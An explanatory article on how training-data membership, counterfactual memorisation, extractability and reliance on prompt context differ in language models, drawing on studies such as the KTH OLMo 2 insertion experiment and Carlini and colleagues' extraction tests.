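# Seen in training versus relied on in the answer: what training-data membership shows about whether a language model answered from memory

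## What it means for a fact to be seen, memorised, recallable and relied on

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, so that its predictions fit that text better.

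A language model's answer can draw on what training left in its parameters and on text supplied with the question, such as a pasted article or a page fetched by a search tool. Finding a fact in the training data does not establish that the model answered from memory, though people often infer this, because there are several steps between the two and each can fail.

### Two places an answer can come from

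Take the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" as a piece of training text. The model reads the first five words and gives "Warsaw" a probability of, say, 0.20. The training procedure turns this into a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability: here about 1.61. It then works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. Next time "Warsaw" might get 0.21, at a loss of 1.56. For a whole text of $n$ tokens the loss is the sum over all positions,

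$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $q_\theta$ is the distribution that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives for the next token.

After the adjustment, the model keeps no copy of the sentence as such, only slight changes to a great many numbers, mixed in with the changes from every other sentence. This is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against picturing a model as a database, because nobody can look up the entry for one training example in the parameters and delete it. An adjustment that favours "Warsaw" after those five words will also usually favour it after similar words, so a model can answer questions that nobody wrote out for it.

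Training a language model on a text makes that text easier for the model to predict. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes how membership inference tests use this effect. If the model predicts a sentence more easily than a comparable one, that counts as a sign that the sentence was in the training data. Such a test gives evidence about what the training data contained, but it doesn't directly show where any particular answer came from.

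The other source is the context, which is all the text available to the model as it produces its answer. Reading the context does not change the model's weights. Instead, the model computes temporary values, called activations, and uses them to generate the answer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these include "key" and "value" vectors for each token read so far. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the information held in activations "activation memory", in contrast to the "parametric memory" in the weights.

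An answer is memory-based (or parametric) if its content comes from what training left in the parameters, and context-based if its content comes from the text in the prompt. The distinction concerns only content, because a model needs its parameters even to read the prompt. Many answers need both sources. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has just landed in the capital of Poland, and asks which composer the main airport there is named after. The prompt supplies Poland, and the parameters have to supply Warsaw and Chopin. If the prompt had said Hungary, the right answer would have been Liszt. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that the two kinds of knowledge can complement or support each other as well as conflict.

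It is easiest to tell whether a model answered from the context or from its parameters when the two give different answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built prompts that create this conflict. One of them states "The capital of Poland is London." and then asks "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A prompt like this, which states a false value for a fact and then asks for the fact, is a substitution conflict. A model that writes "London" has taken the city from the context, while "Warsaw" can only have come from the parameters, since the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

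### A document in the training data, or a fact in the training data

The question "Was it in the training data?" can mean at least two things. Document membership is whether the corpus contained a particular text, such as a given web page. Fact membership is whether anything in the corpus stated a particular fact, in whatever wording, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If a developer left out the encyclopedia article on Poland, the corpus could still state this fact many times, in atlases, travel guides, school quizzes and the Polish sentence "Stolicą Polski jest Warszawa".

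A corpus that contains a document also contains the facts it states, but a corpus that lacks the document may still contain those facts, depending on how widely they circulate. We learn almost nothing about whether a corpus contains a well-known fact about Warsaw from the absence of one page that states it. But if a village schoolteacher's maiden name appears on only one local-history page, the corpus almost certainly contains the name only if it contains that page.

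Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the usual definition of membership counts only records that appear verbatim in the training data, and they doubt that this is always what an auditor cares about. Their example is a leaked line, "Product launch in Q2, 2025". A model trained on "Q2 2025 release" has been trained on the same secret, but the leaked line is a non-member under the usual definition.

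One way to loosen the definition is to allow near-copies. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, fix a measure of distance $d$ between sequences of equal length and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and count a sequence $s$ as a member if the corpus contains any sequence $y$ with $d(y,s) \le \varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives exact membership. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, instead ask separately whether the corpus contains the exact record and whether it contains a near-duplicate. In one of the four possible combinations, the model was trained on a near-duplicate of the disputed page but not on the page itself. That difference could decide a copyright claim over the page, but it hardly matters to whether the model had a chance to learn the fact.

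Even if near-copies count as members, a text can be a non-member while its facts are in the training data, because two texts can state the same fact without sharing a phrase. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) designed *FictionalQA* to include this case. The dataset contains news stories, blog posts and other documents about invented events. In what they call the document split, they train on some documents about each event and hold out others. A held-out document is then a non-member, but its facts can still appear in the training documents about the same event.

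A corpus can also contain conflicting values for the same fact. Kraków was Poland's capital for centuries, and some training text will say so, with or without a date. Augenstein calls the contradictions this can leave in a model's parameters "intra-memory conflict". A claim that "the fact was in the training data" therefore needs to specify which value, because the data included both Warsaw and, less often, Kraków.

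### Seen, memorised, recallable, relied on

A fact is seen if some text in the training data states it. In the running example, the fact is seen if any training text named Warsaw as Poland's capital. This depends only on the corpus, so someone with the corpus and enough time could check it without running the model.

A fact is memorised if seeing it left something in the parameters that the model would otherwise lack. For example, a model has memorised Poland's capital if it would do worse on that fact had its training data contained no statement of it. The comparison matters because a fluent model can predict a lot of text whether or not it has seen that text before. Cooper and colleagues therefore require the model to give the text an unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training data. Counterfactual memorisation applies the same idea to training runs,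 measuring how much better a model does on an item when the item was in its training data than when the same training ran without it.

A model may memorise wording or content. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) illustrates the difference with Paris. Remembering one exact sentence about the French capital is memorisation in the narrow sense, while knowing which city it is, independently of any sentence, is knowledge. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim from factual memorisation, and answering a question about Warsaw requires only the factual kind.

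A fact seen in training isn't necessarily memorised. A single pass over one page, in a corpus of trillions of tokens, may have an effect too small to detect. Even when the model has memorised a fact, that may not depend on any particular page. If the corpus already contains ten thousand statements that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, one more is still a member of the training data, but leaving it out would not change how the model handles Poland.

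A fact is recallable if a prompt that doesn't contain it can bring it out. The natural test is a closed-book question, one that comes with no supporting text: "What is the capital of Poland?" Here a good deal hangs on which prompts count. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw the line with two quantifiers. They grade each question $q$ by the share $g(q)$ of the model's gradable answers that are correct. A model encodes a fact $f$ if

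$$\exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f : g(q) > \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ is a set of tasks that recreate the wording in which the fact originally appeared, and $\tau$ is a threshold, which they set at one half. It knows the fact if

$$\forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > \tau,$$

where $Q_f$ holds questions in different phrasings and in both directions. For Warsaw, an encoding task would be an encyclopedia paragraph on Poland that breaks off just before the city's name. The knowledge questions would include "Which country has Warsaw as its capital?", which runs the other way. One success is enough for encoding, whereas a single failure rules out knowledge.

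A fact can fall between those two definitions if the parameters hold it but an ordinary question doesn't elicit it. The same can happen with exact wording. Cooper and colleagues use "extraction" only for reproducing a memorised sequence by prompting, and they stress that not every memorised sequence can be extracted. A model's failure to produce a text is therefore no evidence that the text was missing from its training data.

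The last notion, reliance, is a property of a single answer to a single prompt. An answer relies on a source if it would have been different had that source been different. Let $A(m,c)$ be the answer a model gives when its parameters hold the value $m$ and its context states the value $c$. The answer relies on the context if changing $c$ while keeping $m$ fixed changes $A$, and on memory if changing $m$ while keeping $c$ fixed changes $A$. In the running example, $A(\text{Warsaw}, \text{London})$, suppose the model answers "London". If replacing London with Lisbon in the prompt changes the answer to "Lisbon", the original answer relied on the context. The matching test for memory would require a twin model trained on a corpus in which every text gave Kraków instead of Warsaw. Training such a model is too expensive for almost everyone, while editing a prompt is free, so most tests of reliance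 change the context.

The edit should replace the stated fact, not delete it. Suppose a prompt correctly says that Poland's capital is Warsaw, and the model answers "Warsaw". If the sentence is deleted, the model may well give the same answer from its parameters, which makes it look as if the first answer didn't depend on the context. If "Warsaw" is replaced with "London" in the prompt, the same model may answer "London". In that case the first answer did rely on the context, even though the model could also have answered from memory.

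A model can recall a fact without relying on it in a given answer. A model that answers "Warsaw" to the closed-book question may answer "London" when the prompt gives that answer, and whether this is a fault depends on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training data has Argentina as football World Cup champions, which should follow a prompt reporting that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. It should not follow a false statement that somebody has inserted into the prompt to mislead it. Fouilhé and colleagues also caution that a model that answers "London" in such a test may never have stored "Warsaw", in which case the context had no stored answer to override.

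### Where membership and the source of the answer come apart

An answer can also rely on memory for a fact that no training text stated, so being relied on doesn't imply being seen. Bogen and colleagues separate observed information, which the training data contain explicitly, from latent information, which someone can derive or elicit from the trained model because of the patterns it has learned. In their example, one training text states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another states that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Neither states that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but a model may still produce that claim. They note that it may be wrong, since Carlos could be attending by video. Answering from the parameters about something the training data never stated is parametric generalisation.

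Crossing fact membership with the source of the answer gives four cases.

| | Answered from memory | Answered from context |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen in training** | A user asks for the capital of Poland and supplies no text. The model answers "Warsaw". | A user pastes the Gettysburg Address with a misprint, "Four score and eight years ago", and asks for its opening words. The model quotes the misprint. |
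| **Not seen in training** | A user asks, with no text supplied, where Carlos will be on Thursday. The model puts the party and Susan's home city together and answers "Philadelphia". | A user pastes this morning's email from the dentist and asks when the appointment is. The model gives the time in the email. |

Training-data membership correctly indicates whether the model answered from memory in the Warsaw and dentist examples. It gives the wrong result for Lincoln's speech, which appeared many times in training but which the model copied from the prompt, and for Carlos, whose whereabouts were in neither the training data nor the prompt. Because cases like these fill the two off-diagonal cells, checking the corpus can't settle where an answer came from. Checking for one document rather than for the fact itself is a separate source of error, because it can put an answer in the wrong row.

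## What including an item in training changes: counterfactual memorisation

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the output doesn't show which training texts were responsible. Researchers measure a text's counterfactual memorisation by comparing models trained with and without it. Training is expensive, so early work used small models. In October 2026, a group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published such a comparison for a language model that another developer had already released.

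### Training with the item and without it

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $D$ be a corpus, let $A$ be a training procedure that turns a set of texts $S$ into a model $A(S)$, and let $M(f,x)$ measure how well a model $f$ does on a text $x$. The counterfactual memorisation of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\, x \in S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\, x \notin S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big],$$

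which is the expected performance on $x$ of models trained with $x$, minus the expected performance on $x$ of models trained without it. For $M$ they used per-token accuracy. The model gets the true text up to each position, and $M$ is the share of positions at which its top guess for the next token is right. A score of 0.3 means that having $x$ in the training data lets the model guess 30 percentage points more of its tokens.

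The two expectations average over the choice of subset and the randomness of training. Without that averaging, the comparison would be mostly noise, because training runs vary too much for the effect of one text among two million to stand out. It would also require training a new pair of models for every text.

Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by training many models once and then, for each text, comparing the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They cut three corpora (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia) to about two million documents each and trained 400 models per corpus, each on its own random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300 or so, which let the same 400 models provide a score for every document in the corpus. As a check, they ranked the documents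 using separate sets of models, and the rankings already agreed closely with 96 models in each set.

A single pair of models can still be informative if one averages over many texts. *TRAP* (2026) shows that when models are trained on random halves of the corpus, two models trained the same way, one with $x$ and one without, give an unbiased estimate of the effect of including $x$. The estimate for any one text is noisy, but averaging over thousands of texts with the same pair reduces the noise. The KTH group's experiment relies on similar averaging.

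To illustrate how the score behaves with invented numbers, suppose there are eight models and three texts of 20 tokens each, and each text was by chance included in the training data of four of the models.

| Text | Accuracy when trained with it | Accuracy when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one page that gives a village schoolteacher's maiden name | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 |
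| One of many pages that name Warsaw as Poland's capital | 0.95, 0.95, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.925 = 0.025 |
| A list of random serial numbers | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |

The schoolteacher's page scores high because nothing else in the corpus could have supplied its content. The Warsaw page scores low because every model can predict it, including models that weren't trained on it. The serial numbers also score low, because hardly any model can learn them even after training on them.

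The scores from the news corpus largely followed this pattern. A 1937 news-agency item printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe laid out as a list scored 0.58. Reports of particular events scored lower. For example, one about a Texas pupil whose school withdrew his suspension scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which differed only in the company, dates and prices, were near the bottom at about 0.036. The hardest texts also scored low, like the serial numbers, and texts of medium difficulty scored highest.

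These numbers are probably larger than they would be for a production model. The models had only about 112 million parameters and were trained on their data 60 times, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores grew with every additional pass. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes over a much larger corpus.

### Why familiar text scores low

If a corpus contains fifty near-copies of a notice, removing one leaves forty-nine, and the model hardly changes. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles that had at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's number of near-duplicates and its counterfactual memorisation score. They wanted the score to fall as duplicates increased, because they aimed to set aside common knowledge (their example is "Paris is a city in France") and isolate what a model learns from one particular document.

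Most other definitions of memorisation depend on whether the model can reproduce the text. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition in their survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, but the predominant test is to give the model 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it continues with the next 50. Repetition makes a passage easier to recite, so these recitation-based tests favour the repeated text that counterfactual memorisation discounts.

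In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that records with near-duplicates had lower counterfactual scores than unique records, but that models recited them better. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. A thousand records were unique. Another hundred came in five versions, the original answer and four copies with one token swapped for a random one. The counterfactual score was the fall in loss on a record when it was in the training data, and it averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. When the researchers asked the models the questions, the overlap between the generated and true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for those with near-duplicates.

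A model trained on three of the five versions had more or less read the answer three times, which helped it recite the answer. But no single version mattered much, because the others supplied nearly the same text. A unique record had about nine times as much influence on the model's prediction as the next most influential record. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was about 1.3.

A counterfactual score measures one document's marginal contribution, which limits its use for tracing an answer to its source. Each of ten thousand pages about Warsaw could score close to zero even if the answer "Warsaw" came entirely from the model's parameters.

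### Contextual memorisation, a stricter threshold

Text that other documents duplicate gets a low counterfactual score. A model may also be able to produce a text because the text follows from a pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking a model to count from 1 to 1000. Many models would probably get this right without having trained on that exact sequence, but a recitation-based test would still record it as memorised if it was in the corpus. Ghosh and colleagues also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker has to memorise more, since the German speaker could have guessed many of the words.

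Their measure, contextual memorisation, counts a text as memorised only if the model does better on it than it ever could have done by learning from everything else. Suppose training makes several passes (epochs) over the data. Write $\ell^{+}_e$ for the loss on a string $s$ after epoch $e$ when $s$ is in the training data, and $\ell^{-}_e$ for the loss on $s$ after the same epoch when it is not. The two scores are

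$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{cf}}_e = \frac{\ell^{-}_e - \ell^{+}_e}{\ell^{-}_e}, \qquad \mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{ctx}}_e = \frac{\min_{k}\ell^{-}_{k} - \ell^{+}_e}{\min_{k}\ell^{-}_{k}},$$

and each counts as zero until its numerator turns positive. The counterfactual score compares the two runs at the same epoch, while the contextual score compares the run that includes $s$ with the best epoch of the run that leaves it out.

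The choice of epoch matters because $\ell^{-}_e$ usually falls and then rises. The model first learns the language in general, which also helps with $s$. Later it starts to memorise the other strings in its training data and gets worse at $s$. The invented losses below illustrate this.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on $s$, trained without $s$ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
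| Loss on $s$, trained with $s$ | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Counterfactual memorisation begins at epoch 2, where the loss of 1.2 is below 1.4. Contextual memorisation begins at epoch 4, when the loss drops below 0.8, the lowest value in the upper row. At epoch 5 the counterfactual score is (1.1 − 0.3)/1.1, or about 0.73, and the contextual score is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.63.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorisation never begins before counterfactual memorisation and that its score is never higher. The lowest loss across all epochs cannot exceed the loss at any particular epoch, so a training loss below that lowest loss is also below $\ell^{-}_e$. Both scores have the form $1 - \ell^{+}_e/b$ for a baseline $b$, so the smaller baseline gives the smaller score.

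They tested the measures on artificial languages, where they knew the grammar and could control how often each string appeared. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a language in which some grammar rules apply much more often than others, and followed three strings of different frequency. A recitation-based test, which counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2, showed the model memorising the most frequent string at epoch 6, the middle one at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A frequent string uses common grammar rules, which the model can learn from other strings, so training on the string itself helps less. The order depended on the language, so this reversal isn't universal.

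"Context" in this work covers the general patterns of a language as well as the text in the prompt. A model that counts to 1000 with no supporting text answers from memory, in the sense that it relies on its parameters, even though the sequence isn't contextually memorised. A low score on either measure therefore doesn't mean an answer came from the prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also estimated how much of an ordinary language model's recitation would still count as memorisation under their stricter standard. They sampled 10,000 strings that earlier work had listed as memorised by Pythia-1B, which was trained on the Pile corpus. Retraining Pythia without each string wasn't feasible, so they used OLMo-1B as a stand-in because it was trained on a different corpus, Dolma. OLMo reproduced 38.52% of the strings at least as accurately as Pythia did. They conclude that these strings are predictable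 and that recitation-based tests overestimate memorisation.

That conclusion holds for strings like a run of consecutive dates, but it is weaker for some of the paper's other examples. One is a long cryptographic checksum that web developers paste into their pages alongside a popular piece of software. It can't be predicted from patterns in English or code, so OLMo almost certainly reproduces it because Dolma contains it too. The same is true of a passage from the Acts of the Apostles. Two models trained on different crawls of the web still share much of their training text, so the 38.52% mixes strings that any model could predict with strings that both models were trained on.

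### One exposure in an official training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at KTH (2026) measure how much one document matters in a language model trained by a developer's normal recipe, a question that studies of small models and artificial languages leave open. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 had released the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model, and a fixed random seed determines the order of the data, so the group could repeat part of the training exactly, apart from the changes they chose to make.

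They repeated the mid-training stage, a final 50 billion tokens that follow about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, falls to zero over this stage. Their candidate documents were mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They formed 7,814 pairs, matching the two documents on source, length and how difficult they were for the model before the stage began. They then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data and left the other out. The inserted documents replaced text in AI2's original data at planned positions and made up 0.135% of the tokens. Otherwise, the new model was trained on the same text in the same order as AI2's own model.

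The measurement has two steps. For each document $d$ they took its gain, the difference between the two models' average log-probability per token,

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{new}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d),$$

and then subtracted the gain of the document that stayed out from the gain of its inserted partner. The coin flip is what makes this difference a measure of the effect of insertion. Many earlier tests compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with later ones, and could pick up differences in topic or style that had nothing to do with training.

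The main result covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and was new to the model. To check for novelty, the group had searched the released training data and replaced any candidate that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it. On average, one exposure raised a document's log-probability by 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token. This multiplies a typical token's probability by $e^{0.0221}$, or about 1.022, which would raise a probability of 0.200 to about 0.204. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and chance could not plausibly explain the size of the average gain.

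It is much harder to tell whether the model was trained on any particular document. The standard deviation of the effect across pairs was 0.0309, larger than the effect itself. Given one inserted and one held-out document chosen at random, guessing that the one with the higher gain was in the training data is right 76.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.767, where 0.5 is chance). But a claim that a particular document was in the training data needs a low false-alarm rate. With the threshold set so that 1% of held-out documents are wrongly flagged, the test detects 3.8% of the inserted ones. A standardised version of the score, which accounts for how much each document's tokens vary, detects 8.8%.

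Those figures overstate what someone outside the laboratory could achieve, because they rely on the exact twin. When the group compared against the published model from before mid-training instead, the AUC fell to 0.603. Methods that use only the model under test scored between 0.517 and 0.566. The trace is easy to detect when items are pooled, though. Given the twin and suitable non-members, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted side of the pairs.

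The kind of text also affects how easily the trace can be detected. The average effect was similar for StackExchange posts and arXiv papers, at 0.0251 and 0.0232, but with a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of the posts and only 5.5% of the papers. The posts are short and formulaic, and their scores vary much less than the papers' scores, so a small shift is easier to detect.

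### Repetition and forgetting

The group inserted some arXiv papers into the training data up to 32 times to see how repetition mattered. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies in training | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

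The effect was 0.3281 at 16 copies and 0.7258 at 32 copies, and the effect at 32 copies about doubles the probability of a typical token. The detection rates are rough, because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs and a single unusual document could set the threshold. Even so, most papers became detectable between four and eight copies.

The trace also fades as training continues. The group measured this by scoring every document on copies of the model saved during training. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had an initial effect of 0.0843, of which 21% survived to the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.0217, because the learning rate had fallen by then, but 82% of it survived. Both sets ended with an effect of about 0.018, so the fading isn't visible from the finished model alone. That match is an accident of this learning-rate schedule.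 The true fading is somewhat greater than these figures show, because the first saved copy after an insertion was made about 500 updates later on average.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, saw a similar decline when they changed one row of one batch. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch and inserted a 194-token passage into the training data of 24 of them at step 200 of 9,536. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step. Fifty steps later, models trained on a given prose passage predicted it better than models trained on a different one, by 0.039 nats for a passage about an invented person and 0.044 for one about a real person. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

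Some trace of the passages may have remained. Speck and Shepard could have reliably detected final differences only down to about 0.025 and 0.079 nats for the two passages. The average trace in OLMo 2, 0.0221 nats, is smaller than either, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. The two results are compatible, though the small models may also have lost the passages completely.

The group put both twins through AI2's full post-training recipe, which turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, training it on preferences between answers, and then applying reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect that remained in OLMo 2 at the end of mid-training was still there. But across pairs, the effects before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so a document that left a relatively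 strong trace in the base model might leave a weak one in the assistant.

### Papers the model never read

The held-out documents, meant as a neutral baseline, also became more probable. ArXiv papers that neither twin had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token in the new model, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for arXiv papers. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and roughly two thirds of that gain would have occurred without insertion.

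Banaei and colleagues call this domain spillover. Of the 67.3 million tokens they inserted, 60.8 million came from arXiv papers, and training on so many papers made the model better at papers in general. Wikipedia pages that were left out gained 0.0107, and StackExchange posts gained 0.0066. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs could explain some of the shift, and the group could not fully separate their effect from that of the data. But the largest shift was in the source that supplied most of the inserted text, which suggests that the data caused it.

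Zhang and colleagues had already observed a narrower form of this spillover when they used their 400 models to measure how training on one document affects predictions on another. For example, training on a news article about a turkey meat recall slightly improved the models' predictions on another outlet's report of the same recall. In OLMo 2, spillover required only that the papers be the same kind of text, not that they describe the same event.

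A rise in a document's probability after training isn't good evidence that the document was in the training data. One test compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the training data, and wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Collecting more papers would not help, because they would all differ from the posts in the same way. The comparison has to use unseen documents from the same source as those being tested.

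The spillover also makes it harder to treat each document as either memorised or not. Most of the new model's gain on an inserted arXiv paper came from training on other papers. A model can learn a paper's notation, stock phrases and perhaps some of its facts from other papers, so knowing whether the paper was in the corpus would not show where the model learned them.

### From a document's probability to an answer

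Training on an item once changes a model slightly and unevenly. This conclusion rests mainly on one stage of training in a single one-billion-parameter model, and larger models may retain more from one exposure. The KTH group also inserted thousands of documents together, so their figure is the average effect of membership under that joint change, not the effect of adding one document while everything else stays fixed.

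They measured how well the model predicts a document's text and did not ask it questions about the content. One of their side experiments suggests that the two could differ. For 271 pairs of papers, the model had trained on text taken from the LaTeX source, the markup the papers were written in. When they scored the same papers using text extracted from the PDFs, the effect was about 35% as large, with a wide margin of error. Much of the effect seems to depend on the form of the text, and a question about a paper's findings differs from the LaTeX text more than the PDF text does.

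An average change of 2% in token probability would also rarely alter an answer. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60 and "Kraków" 0.10, multiplying either by 1.022 still leaves "Warsaw" ahead. The ranking could change only if two candidates were almost tied. However, the change may be larger than average at a few tokens, such as the surname in the schoolteacher's page, and an answer would depend on those tokens. Someone could test this by asking both twins questions about the inserted documents and counting how often their answers differ.

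## Stored facts that do not come out: extractability and recall

Training on a document can make it more probable under a model without making the model able to produce it. Testing whether the model can produce the document requires prompting the model, and the output depends heavily on the prompt.

### Completing a training passage

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define the recitation-based test precisely. They call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain some $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when prompted with $p$. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My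 phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The researchers ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Each test sequence was between 50 and 500 tokens long and counted as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. Most sequences in the corpus are rare, so the researchers oversampled repeated ones. The trends in their results are therefore more informative than the absolute extraction rates.

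Larger models reproduced more of the sequences, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to reproduce sequences that occurred more often in the corpus. Longer prompts raised the rate too. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. An auditor who used only 50-token prompts would therefore have found about half as much memorised text in that model as one who used 450-token prompts.

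Some of these completions need no memory of the particular passage. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences from the Pile, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time when given the first 950, and the largest GPT-2 model did so 2% of the time.

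The trend with size held within a family of models but not between families. The 66-billion-parameter model from another family, OPT, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had trained it on data that overlapped with the Pile, after removing duplicates. The researchers couldn't tell whether the removal of duplicates or other differences in the data explained the result.

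Exact matching also misses text that the model has plainly learned. The largest GPT-Neo model failed the test on some sequences that occurred thousands of times in the Pile, and many of its attempts differed from the original only in characters that didn't affect the meaning. Among sequences repeated about 100 times, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the corpus after the same prompt. The additional matches came from other training texts with the same opening.

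### Trying more than once

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different outputs. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can hide a memorised passage. In one example, the model's top choice matched the first 36 tokens of the true continuation. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output diverged from the passage. Had it picked the correct token, every later token of the true continuation would have ranked first. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

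Their measure replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let $p_z$ be the chance that one attempt produces the continuation. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$, so reaching a chance of $p$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

attempts. With $p_z = 0.162$, four attempts give a slightly better than even chance and fourteen give more than 90%.

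A single pass of the model is enough to calculate $p_z$ without running all those attempts, because $p_z$ is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities. Long recitations are rare because these probabilities multiply. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time, but at 0.90 per token it does so only about 0.5% of the time. The small effect of a single exposure also compounds. If it raised every token's probability by the KTH group's average of 2.2%, a 50-token passage would become about three times as probable. For most passages, the starting probability is so low that tripling it makes no practical difference.

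Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence that is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, sampling raised these figures to 9.04% and 16.07%. But if each passage must have at least an even chance of appearing, sampling from the 2.8B model needs more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate, so a user who tries only a few times sees less than that rate suggests. The choice of method can also change which model seems to have memorised more. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but a lower one with sampling.

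With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, the researchers tried to generate 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that they treated as unseen. For 0.3% of the spam emails and 4.4% of the Enron passages, the model had a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 attempts. Spam and company correspondence are different kinds of text, so this comparison has the same weakness as the KTH group's test of papers against forum posts. The gap is probably too large for this difference to explain fully, but unseen Enron emails would have been a better control.

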